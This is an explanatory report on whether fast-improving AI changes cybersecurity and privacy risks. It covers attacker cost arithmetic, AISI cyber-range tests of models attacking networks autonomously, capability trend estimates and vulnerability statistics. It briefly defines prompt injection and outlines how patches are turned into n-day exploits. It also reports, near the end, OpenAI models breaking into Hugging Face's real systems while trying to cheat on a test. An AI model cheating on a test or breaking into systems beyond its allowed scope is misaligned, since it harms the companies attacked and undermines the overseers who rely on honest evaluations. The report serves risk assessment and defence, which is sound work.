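# Does Accelerating AI Capability Change the Security and Privacy Risks of Technology?

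## What is a risk profile, and what would count as a change in it?

Computer security protects computers, networks and the data on them from people who have no right to use them. Privacy is broader and concerns what other people can learn about a person and what they do with that information. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects both. Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text to read and write prose and computer code. They can search software for mistakes, carry out parts of an attack and pick out facts about people from large collections of documents, and they are getting better at all of these tasks. To judge whether this improvement changes the risks of technology, we first need to know what a risk consists of and how to recognize a change in it.

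In its risk lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, determined by its likelihood and consequences. A risk profile describes the risks to an entity; a factory's might cover structural failure, mechanical breakdown and insider threats. A technology's risk profile is the set of harms it can cause, including how likely and severe each harm is and whom it affects. The profile can therefore change even when total damage stays the same, for example if losses shift from banks to pensioners. Crime is also what DHS calls an adaptive risk, because criminals change their behaviour in response to defences, so better security at one site may only make another more attractive.

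### The basic terms, in one case

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones, which its developers had named Coruna. The kit gives an everyday example of most of the field's vocabulary. An asset is a thing of value that someone wants to protect, in this case a phone and its contents, which for some owners included access to cryptocurrency. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design should forbid. One flaw in the iPhone's web software let a malicious page run its own code on the phone. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and the kit contained 23. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Apple issued one for the web flaw on 22 January 2024, in iOS 17.3.

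The attackers changed during 2025. Google first captured parts of the kit in February, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it on chosen targets. That summer, a group of suspected Russian spies used it on visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals had put it on many fake Chinese finance sites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone. Google does not know how the kit got from one group to the next, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

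Before Apple patched it, the web flaw was a zero-day, meaning one that attackers use before the maker knows of it. According to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, the name came to refer to how long the maker has had to fix the problem. By 2025 the flaw was an n-day, meaning one that attackers use after it has been disclosed and patched. The patch had been available for over a year, but people who had not installed it were still vulnerable.

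The flaw also has a public identifier, CVE-2024-23222. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE as a unique label for one specific vulnerability. The label lets a phone maker, a security firm and a hospital's IT department confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. A yearly total of CVEs measures how many flaws people disclosed, but it does not measure harm and it misses flaws that never received a label. Google could match only 12 of Coruna's 23 exploits to a CVE.

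Companies are often as slow as phone owners to install security updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the case of Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. On 6 March 2017, the makers of software that Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. Staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. A government survey cited in the paper found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

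### Barriers, and facts that no barrier protected

Somebody got past a barrier at Equifax, but much loss of privacy happens without a break-in. According to NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy*, guidance from the US standards agency, security programmes protect information and systems from unauthorised access and use, while privacy programmes manage the risks that data processing creates for individuals, from collection to disposal. Good security helps privacy but cannot be enough, because processing can harm people without a security incident. Suppose a woman posts the times of her morning runs, a charity lists her among its donors, and a public register lists her as the owner of her house. Without breaking into anything, someone who combines the three can learn her address, get some idea of her means, and guess when the house is empty.

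The effort of putting them together protects her. American law has called this protection "practical obscurity" since 1989. A CBS news correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for its rap sheet on Charles Medico, a businessman whose family firm was, according to state investigators, dominated by organised crime figures. A rap sheet summarises a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, and the journalists wanted only what was already on public record. An appeals court thought a person's privacy interest in such material was minimal at best. On 22 March 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), published by the Justice Department, which won the case.

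In the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, Justice Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in a single place. He adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for what Medico stood to lose, which was the protection that information has when it isn't secret but takes too much effort and expense to find and combine. He also argued that spending federal funds to compile and index these files showed that the items in them were not otherwise freely available. The ruling governed what federal agencies must hand over on request. It did not restrict private searches, which were limited only by the effort and expense involved.

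### The attacker's calculation

Cost protects bank accounts in much the same way. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which people often use in passwords and security questions. An attacker who knows the name may get into the occasional account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016) used such cases in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* to explain why most people ignore most security advice without being regularly harmed. Two billion people were online when he wrote, so even two million attackers would have been outnumbered a thousand to one.

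Herley's condition for a money-seeking attacker is that the average gain must exceed the cost. The average runs over all attempts, failures included, and the cost covers finding the victim and turning access into money. For a single target, with p the chance of success, G the gain and C the cost of an attempt, an attack pays when

p × G > C.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the same condition divided by the gain, so that an attack is worthwhile when its probability of success, p, exceeds the ratio of its cost, C, to its value. More capable AI can both raise p and lower C.

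An invented example shows the effect of a fall in the cost of an attack. The attack succeeds one time in ten, and there are 1,000 possible targets. Ten are worth $100,000 each to the attacker, 90 are worth $10,000 each and 900 are worth $500 each. The attacker therefore gains an average of $10,000, $1,000 or $50 per attempt, depending on the target.

| Cost per attempt | Targets worth attacking | Expected successes | Expected takings | Expected profit |
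|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10 | 1 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| $200 | 100 | 10 | $190,000 | $170,000 |
| $20 | 1,000 | 100 | $235,000 | $215,000 |

The attacker spends $20,000 in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the number of victims rises a hundredfold, but the amount the attacker takes only slightly more than doubles. Nearly all the new victims are poor, and nobody would have attacked them at the old price.

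The table assumes that the attacker can tell who is rich. An attacker who can't would gain an average of $235 per attempt across all 1,000 people, and so would attack no one if each attempt cost $2,000. Finding the right victims is hard. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs wealth to be both visible and concentrated among a few people. Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he must find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among the profitable people as among the rest. A tool that reads large amounts of material cheaply could therefore bring in new victims even if the attack itself cost as much as before.

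In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to make than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have left the small program alone. Because attacks relied on human labour, attackers also had to choose between studying one rich victim closely and treating millions identically, as ordinary ransomware does when it locks every victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

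Carlini and colleagues argued that language models remove the need to choose, and tested part of the claim on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. The scanner cost $1.50 to run and the model $60 to $100, so by their arithmetic the model was more profitable once a password was worth more than 40 cents. They conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in May 2025, but noted that one small model already beat the original GPT-4 on precision at a hundredth of the price.

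Figures like these should be read with care, because computing is only one part of C. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used a language model to compose and carry out a ransomware attack for about 70 cents per run. That sum does not cover getting the money out. Herley observed that because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, thieves with stolen passwords need accomplices to pass the money on, and the supply of accomplices is what limits the trade. Murphy and Stone add the risk of arrest, which deters some attacks that would otherwise be profitable, though they expect AI to make culprits harder to identify.

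Not all attackers want money. Curiosity, ideology, espionage and war have also motivated attacks, and the inequality is a poor guide to these. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that investigators attributed to North Korea, locked hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. Because an attack can do far more damage than it earns, the takings column in the table is a lower bound on victims' losses.

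For ordinary crime, though, the calculation describes a protection that many organisations depend on, knowingly or not. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organisations. They have old software, few security staff and slow patching, and their managers may have assumed, with some reason, that nobody would bother to attack them. Their position resembles Medico's, because finding the records and hacking the firms were both possible but too much trouble.

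### Level, rate and rising rate

"Accelerating capability" conflates three quantities. The level of capability is what AI systems can do at a given moment. The rate of growth is how fast that level rises, and it determines how long everyone else has to adapt. Acceleration, strictly speaking, is an increase in that rate. A capability that doubles every year is growing fast, but it is accelerating in this sense only if its doubling time gets shorter.

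Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, gave figures for the first two. AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The half hour is a level, which models have since far exceeded, and the threefold rise in a year is a rate. These two measurements can't show whether the rate is itself rising, because that takes at least three. Bengio and colleagues thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, hold steady or speed up dramatically.

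The invented example shows why the difference matters to a defender. Suppose an attempt costs $2,000 at first and the cost halves every year. The 90 middling targets become worth attacking after one year, when the cost drops below $1,000. The 900 poorest are safe until it drops below $50, which takes about five years and four months. If the cost instead halves every six months from the end of the second year, the poorest targets lose their protection after about three years and eight months. A defender in that group who measured the trend correctly at two years and planned by it would lose protection 20 months earlier than expected.

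Waiting for better data is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and acting late may leave society exposed. The faster AI capability advances, the less time there is to act after the evidence becomes adequate and before it is too late.

### Three tests for a change

A risk profile can change in amount. This happens when a known harm becomes more frequent or more damaging, but affects much the same people, and existing defences still work if there are more of them. Counts of attacks and losses can show whether this has happened, provided they measure harm and not how much is disclosed.

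A known harm passes the threshold test if it has grown enough that some protection people relied on fails. Applying the test requires naming the protection, the people who relied on it and the level at which it fails. In the example, the 900 poorest targets were protected because they were not worth attacking, and that protection fails when the cost of an attempt falls to $50. The effect can be abrupt even when the cause is gradual, and a total can obscure it. When the cost falls from $200 to $20, total takings rise by only 24%, which looks like a modest change in amount, but each of the 900 goes from no risk to a one-in-ten risk.

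A risk passes the novelty test if it has no earlier counterpart. This is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because the result depends on how broadly the risk is described. Email fraud, for example, was new only in its use of email. It helps to check whether defences against the older risk still work. One candidate for a new risk is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it, written so that the system follows it as an instruction. This clearly resembles forging an order that a clerk obeys, and the dispute is over whether the remedies for forged orders work on AI systems.

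## How fast are AI systems getting better at attacking computers?

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, announced that two models had broken into the hardest cyber range it had ever built. A cyber range is a practice network of simulated machines that a model has to attack on its own, planning many steps and recovering when one fails. This one, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, got in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in on all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed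 every time.

The attacks were also cheap. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both time and price fell by more than 60%. These dollar amounts are the computing part of C, the cost of an attempt in the attacker's calculation. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had expected it to last much longer.

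Several features of the test made the models' job easier. AISI disabled the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists others. The machines had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences, and the software lacked the most recent patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first getting past the outer ones. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that this amounted to starting with a foothold inside. The test therefore measured how well a model moves through a secured network after entry, but not whether it could do so unnoticed. AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling",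 because a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved it.

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and devices, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Some of the successes involved previously unreported flaws. Irregular also ran separate tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection by security tools, which Zero Energy did not test. The two models scored almost the same on evasion, 52% and 51%.

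OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that. To get this rating, a model must either develop working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. The two assessments are compatible if by "fully hardened" Irregular meant something tougher than a well-configured network that nobody is monitoring.

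### Measuring a cyber time horizon

These tests show that models have become more capable since the summer, but pass-or-fail results can't show how fast they are improving. To measure the rate, researchers need a scale that gives both weak and strong models a score. One such scale is the cyber time horizon, which is the length of security task that a model completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs.

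AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. The tasks include attacking web applications and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. The researchers defined each task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

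Next they run each model on every task under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Short tasks usually succeed and long ones usually fail, so the researchers can fit a curve to success against task length. A common choice is the logistic curve, which for a task of length t gives a probability of success of

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). A horizon means little without its success rate, since a hypothetical model with h equal to three hours and b equal to 1 has an 80% horizon of only 45 minutes.

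To find the trend, the researchers plot the horizon of each leading model against its date and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the set, because models easily finish some tasks that people find hard, and fail at others that people do quickly.

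### From eight months to under five

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research used the same general method on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the results. The table also includes AISI's calculation from data collected by METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering.

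| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Lyptus's figures are the better evidence of acceleration in the strict sense, because they cover seven years. The 50% horizon it measured rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is a 360-fold rise, or about eight and a half doublings. If each doubling since the start of 2024 took 5.7 months, the earlier ones must have averaged roughly 14 months.

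AISI's revision is harder to interpret. The horizon's growth may have sped up between November and February, or the first estimate may have been too low, since each estimate rests on only a few models. When AISI refitted the curve leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times. This check cannot detect an error that affects every model. Such an error is possible for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them.

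The token limit also has a large effect. Lyptus found that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model had ten million tokens per task instead of two million. On Lyptus's recent trend, that gain equals about ten months of progress, but an attacker can get it immediately by paying for more tokens. Researchers keep the limit fixed so that they can compare models across years, but AISI observes that newer models benefit more from extra tokens. A fixed limit therefore understates what the newest models can do, and probably how fast they are improving.

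In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far above AISI's earlier trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Because the models hardly ever failed, AISI could not estimate how long a task would have to be before they started to fail. It could therefore conclude that both models had beaten the trend, but not whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

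Success rates at each level of difficulty have climbed similarly, and this simpler measure doesn't depend on estimates of how many hours tasks take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' average success rate on "apprentice" tasks, meant for people with one to three years of experience, had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. No model had completed an expert task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience, before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI measured Mythos Preview's success rate on expert tasks at 73%.

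Any such score also depends on which tasks the testers choose. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. One possible reason is that the model's training text included the older flaws or discussions of them.

### The 32-step network

Ranges avoid some of these problems because they require a model to carry out a whole attack. AISI has tested many models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four connected sections. The attack has 32 steps and begins after the intruder has gained initial access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

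Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps, according to NSFOCUS's *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026). In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding on 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also succeeded on 3 of 10. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the difference between three successes and six, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did on 3 of 10 attempts. Developers can evidently improve a model's abilities between public releases, so a trend fitted to release dates may miss part of the change.

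Progress has also been less regular than a single doubling time suggests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. In July, the trend across these two OpenAI models alone might have seemed to be flattening. GPT-6 Astra then solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's real-system challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI, which repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

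The Last Ones was an easier target than Zero Energy. It had known weaknesses, no defensive software and no one defending it, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, an intruder that set off alarms might lose access after the fifth step because an employee noticed. Completing all 32 steps shows that a model can plan and sustain a long attack, but not how often it would succeed against an organisation that actively defends itself. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges for this reason.

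AISI can also include only the models it gets to test. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing. If developers withhold their strongest models, the published trend will lag behind the true one, and outsiders won't know by how much.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

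Most of the models discussed so far are closed, meaning people use them through a service the developer controls. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. These controls don't work reliably for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. How long defenders have to prepare therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models acquire an ability.

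The newest comparison is between Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Going by release dates, Kimi is about five months behind. On one range, Kimi completed the attack on 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 on 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither solved Zero Energy, so the two Astra models are ahead of both.

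AISI had measured the lag in July by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed similarly and counting the months between their releases. The best open-weight model then was GLM-5.2, from June. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these two comparisons. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the estimated lag was 6 to 10 months. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months falls inside the 4 to 7 month range.

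The lag depends on the kind of task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models even when new. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, and AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

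When progress is this fast, a lag of a few months also means a considerable difference in ability. If the leading models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind has a horizon about a third to just over half as long.

Open-weight models may be far cheaper, though, for work they can do. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents, about one forty-fifth as much.

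## Are more flaws being found, and are more being used in attacks?

AISI and Irregular tested what AI systems can do under controlled conditions. Records from outside the laboratory show what has happened since. CVE totals count discovered flaws, and catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities list the ones that someone has seen attackers use. Neither records what victims lost. In 2026, the number of discovered flaws has grown very fast and the number known to be exploited has grown more slowly. Figures on victims' losses are too sparse to show a trend.

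### The surge in disclosures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports the number of flaws disclosed each month. That number rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). By mid-November, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 48,196 in all of 2025.

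The pace seems to have quickened again in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, had counted 57,883 CVEs by the end of August. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 on the morning of 14 November. If the two counts are comparable, people disclosed about 16,000 flaws a month between those dates. Trackers rarely agree exactly, partly because they update at different times, so one can pass 100,000 before another does.

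AI is not the only reason for the growth. The CVE Program now allows many more organisations to issue identifiers, and many software makers routinely file records for their own products. Zero Day Clock warns that its data cannot separate more searching from more record-keeping. The rise also began before AI systems were very good at finding flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that annual submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. A few companies with large batches of disclosures, including Oracle and the router firm Totolink, also account for many of the 2026 records.

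The research group Epoch AI (2026) avoided one of these problems by counting only flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. Before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, these organisations had never published more than about 490 high- and critical-severity flaws in a month. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. This fivefold rise can't be due to new issuers of CVE numbers, because the group was fixed. Epoch AI cautions that more people may have been looking for flaws, although the announcements about AI presumably prompted many of them to look.

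Individual products show the same jump. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on one day each month. The monthly release covered 200 flaws in June (Rapid7, 2026). In July it covered 622, plus another 427 in Chromium, the open-source code underlying Chrome and other browsers (SANS, 2026). VulnCheck, a vulnerability data firm, measured a 563% increase in disclosed Chrome flaws. It considered AI the most likely cause but had no confirmation of which tools Google used.

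Google's analysts also compared flaws that AI had probably found with all the others. Half of the AI-found flaws and 26% of the others allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine from a distance. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning broadly.

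*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but still made up only 3% of all disclosures. Google counts a flaw as high-risk only if attackers can exploit it reliably and without overcoming major obstacles, so its count is much lower than Epoch AI's, which relies on the severity scores in CVE records.

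### More exploited flaws, but a smaller share

Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by roughly 70%, from 10.5 to about 18. VulnCheck's catalogue shows slower growth. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. Rapid7, a security firm, found no growth. In Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026), its vice president Christiaan Beek said that high- and critical-severity disclosures had doubled in a year to 8,539 in the latest quarter, while confirmed exploitation "dropped slightly" to 40 flaws. The same article also mentions an increase of up to 40% in newly exploited flaws, which contradicts Beek.

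These totals differ so much because each organisation sees different attacks. In the first half of 2026, 79 of VulnCheck's outside sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw. VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that it watches. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these decoys, but the list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) included only 12 of those 61.

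Better record-keeping may have inflated these counts too. Zero Day Clock argues that wider rights to issue CVE numbers raised disclosure totals but not exploitation totals, but Garrity's data suggest they raised both. The number of exploited CVEs in the VulnCheck catalogue rose sharply from 2024, when firms that protect WordPress websites began issuing CVE numbers for many more flaws in add-ons. Software for managing websites accounted for a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026. By Zero Day Clock's own count, exploited flaws in such software rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, while those in operating systems barely changed. Some attacks of this kind may have gone unrecorded before, but attackers may also be turning to small websites, whose owners, like Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations, have few staff and little money for security.

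N-days accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in exploitation in Google's figures, although zero-days were still the majority. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, which means that n-days nearly tripled, from about two and a half to seven. August alone had 22 zero-days, while the other seven months averaged about nine, hardly more than in 2025. One month is too little to show whether the pattern has changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in its review of 2025 that it may not see every zero-day.

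The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the average flaw becomes less likely to be exploited. That number equals the number of flaws disclosed multiplied by the share that attackers exploit. At a constant share of 1.4%, a year with 48,000 disclosures would produce 672 exploited flaws, and a year with 100,000 would produce 1,400. The share would have to halve to offset a doubling of disclosures.

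The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited has fallen so far, but not by enough to reduce the number exploited. Garrity calculated that the share peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later. Between those two half-years, disclosures grew by 45% and exploited flaws by 10%, so defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with and had to find them among many more unexploited ones.

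Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws exploited was still about 1.4% in mid-November. Applied to CVE.ICU's total, that share would give nearly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, almost three times VulnCheck's count at the end of June. If the two figures are comparable, exploitation sped up sharply in the second half of the year. But Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 at the end of August, so either exploitation rose exceptionally fast in the autumn or the sources count exploited flaws differently.

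VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first exploited in a period by the number disclosed in that period. Many of the exploited flaws were disclosed earlier, so the percentage also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a particular new flaw. Attackers won't exploit some of the flaws disclosed in 2026 until 2027 or later. A rise in disclosures can therefore lower the percentage immediately, even if exploitation eventually catches up.

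### Are attackers getting faster?

Garrity found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The fastest attacks did not become more common, however, so the lower median does not show that attackers became 40 days faster. Attackers began using roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. The share of exploited flaws that they used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

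The surge in disclosures could itself have lowered the median time from publication to exploitation. Suppose attackers always start using one flaw in 100 two months after publication and another one in 100 after two years. If disclosures double this year, the number of flaws exploited at two months soon doubles too, but those exploited at two years still come from an earlier year with fewer disclosures. The median falls even though attackers have not become faster.

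Rapid7's 2026 annual report has stronger evidence that the quick attacks are getting quicker. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. CISA's list is far shorter than VulnCheck's, which helps explain why the median is 5 days for CISA's list and 80 for VulnCheck's. The CISA median also depends on how promptly the agency adds flaws, so part of the drop could come from CISA adding them sooner.

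AI could plausibly speed up n-day attacks. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines a patch changed. An attacker can work out the mistake from those lines, write an input that triggers it, and test that input on an unpatched copy. Language models can help with each step. Google's analysts think attackers may now find this easier than discovering new zero-days, but they do not claim to have shown it.

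A flaw in software from the American company BeyondTrust shows how little time an n-day can leave defenders. Support staff use the software to control other people's computers remotely, and the flaw, CVE-2026-1731, let an attacker run commands on it without logging in. The security firm Hacktron found the flaw with AI-assisted "variant analysis", which Intel 471 (2026) describes as searching for patterns similar to known flaws. The dates come from advisories by Hive Pro (2026) and GCVE (2026) and from Google's observations of the attackers.

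| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Hacktron finds the flaw |
| 2 February | BeyondTrust patches the systems it runs for customers in the cloud |
| 6 February | BeyondTrust discloses the flaw and releases a patch for customers who run the software themselves |
| 10 February | Demonstration exploit code appears; by this date one group of attackers is using the flaw |
| 13 February | Five more groups have joined in by this date; CISA adds the flaw to its list |
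| 16 February | CISA's deadline for fixing it |

Hacktron (2026) found about 11,000 BeyondTrust installations exposed to the internet. Customers ran about 8,500 of these themselves, and those installations remained vulnerable until the customers patched them. The security firm watchTowr advised anyone who had not patched to assume that attackers were already inside, according to The Stack's *Exploitation of critical BeyondTrust bug now underway* (2026). Google saw the intruders steal data, install more malware and use victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

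AI helped the defenders first in this case. Cloud customers had the patch four days before the public knew about the flaw, and without Hacktron's search an attacker might have found it before a patch existed. Once the flaw was disclosed, everyone else had to install the patch before attackers could exploit it. Even a company that installed security updates within two weeks could have been exposed for ten days after the first attacks. Attackers sometimes moved this fast before they had AI, so this case alone can't show that AI sped up the attacks.

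AI's role is clearer in an incident that OpenAI reported in late July. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The attack took place on real systems outside the test, though no criminal directed it.

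### Project Glasswing

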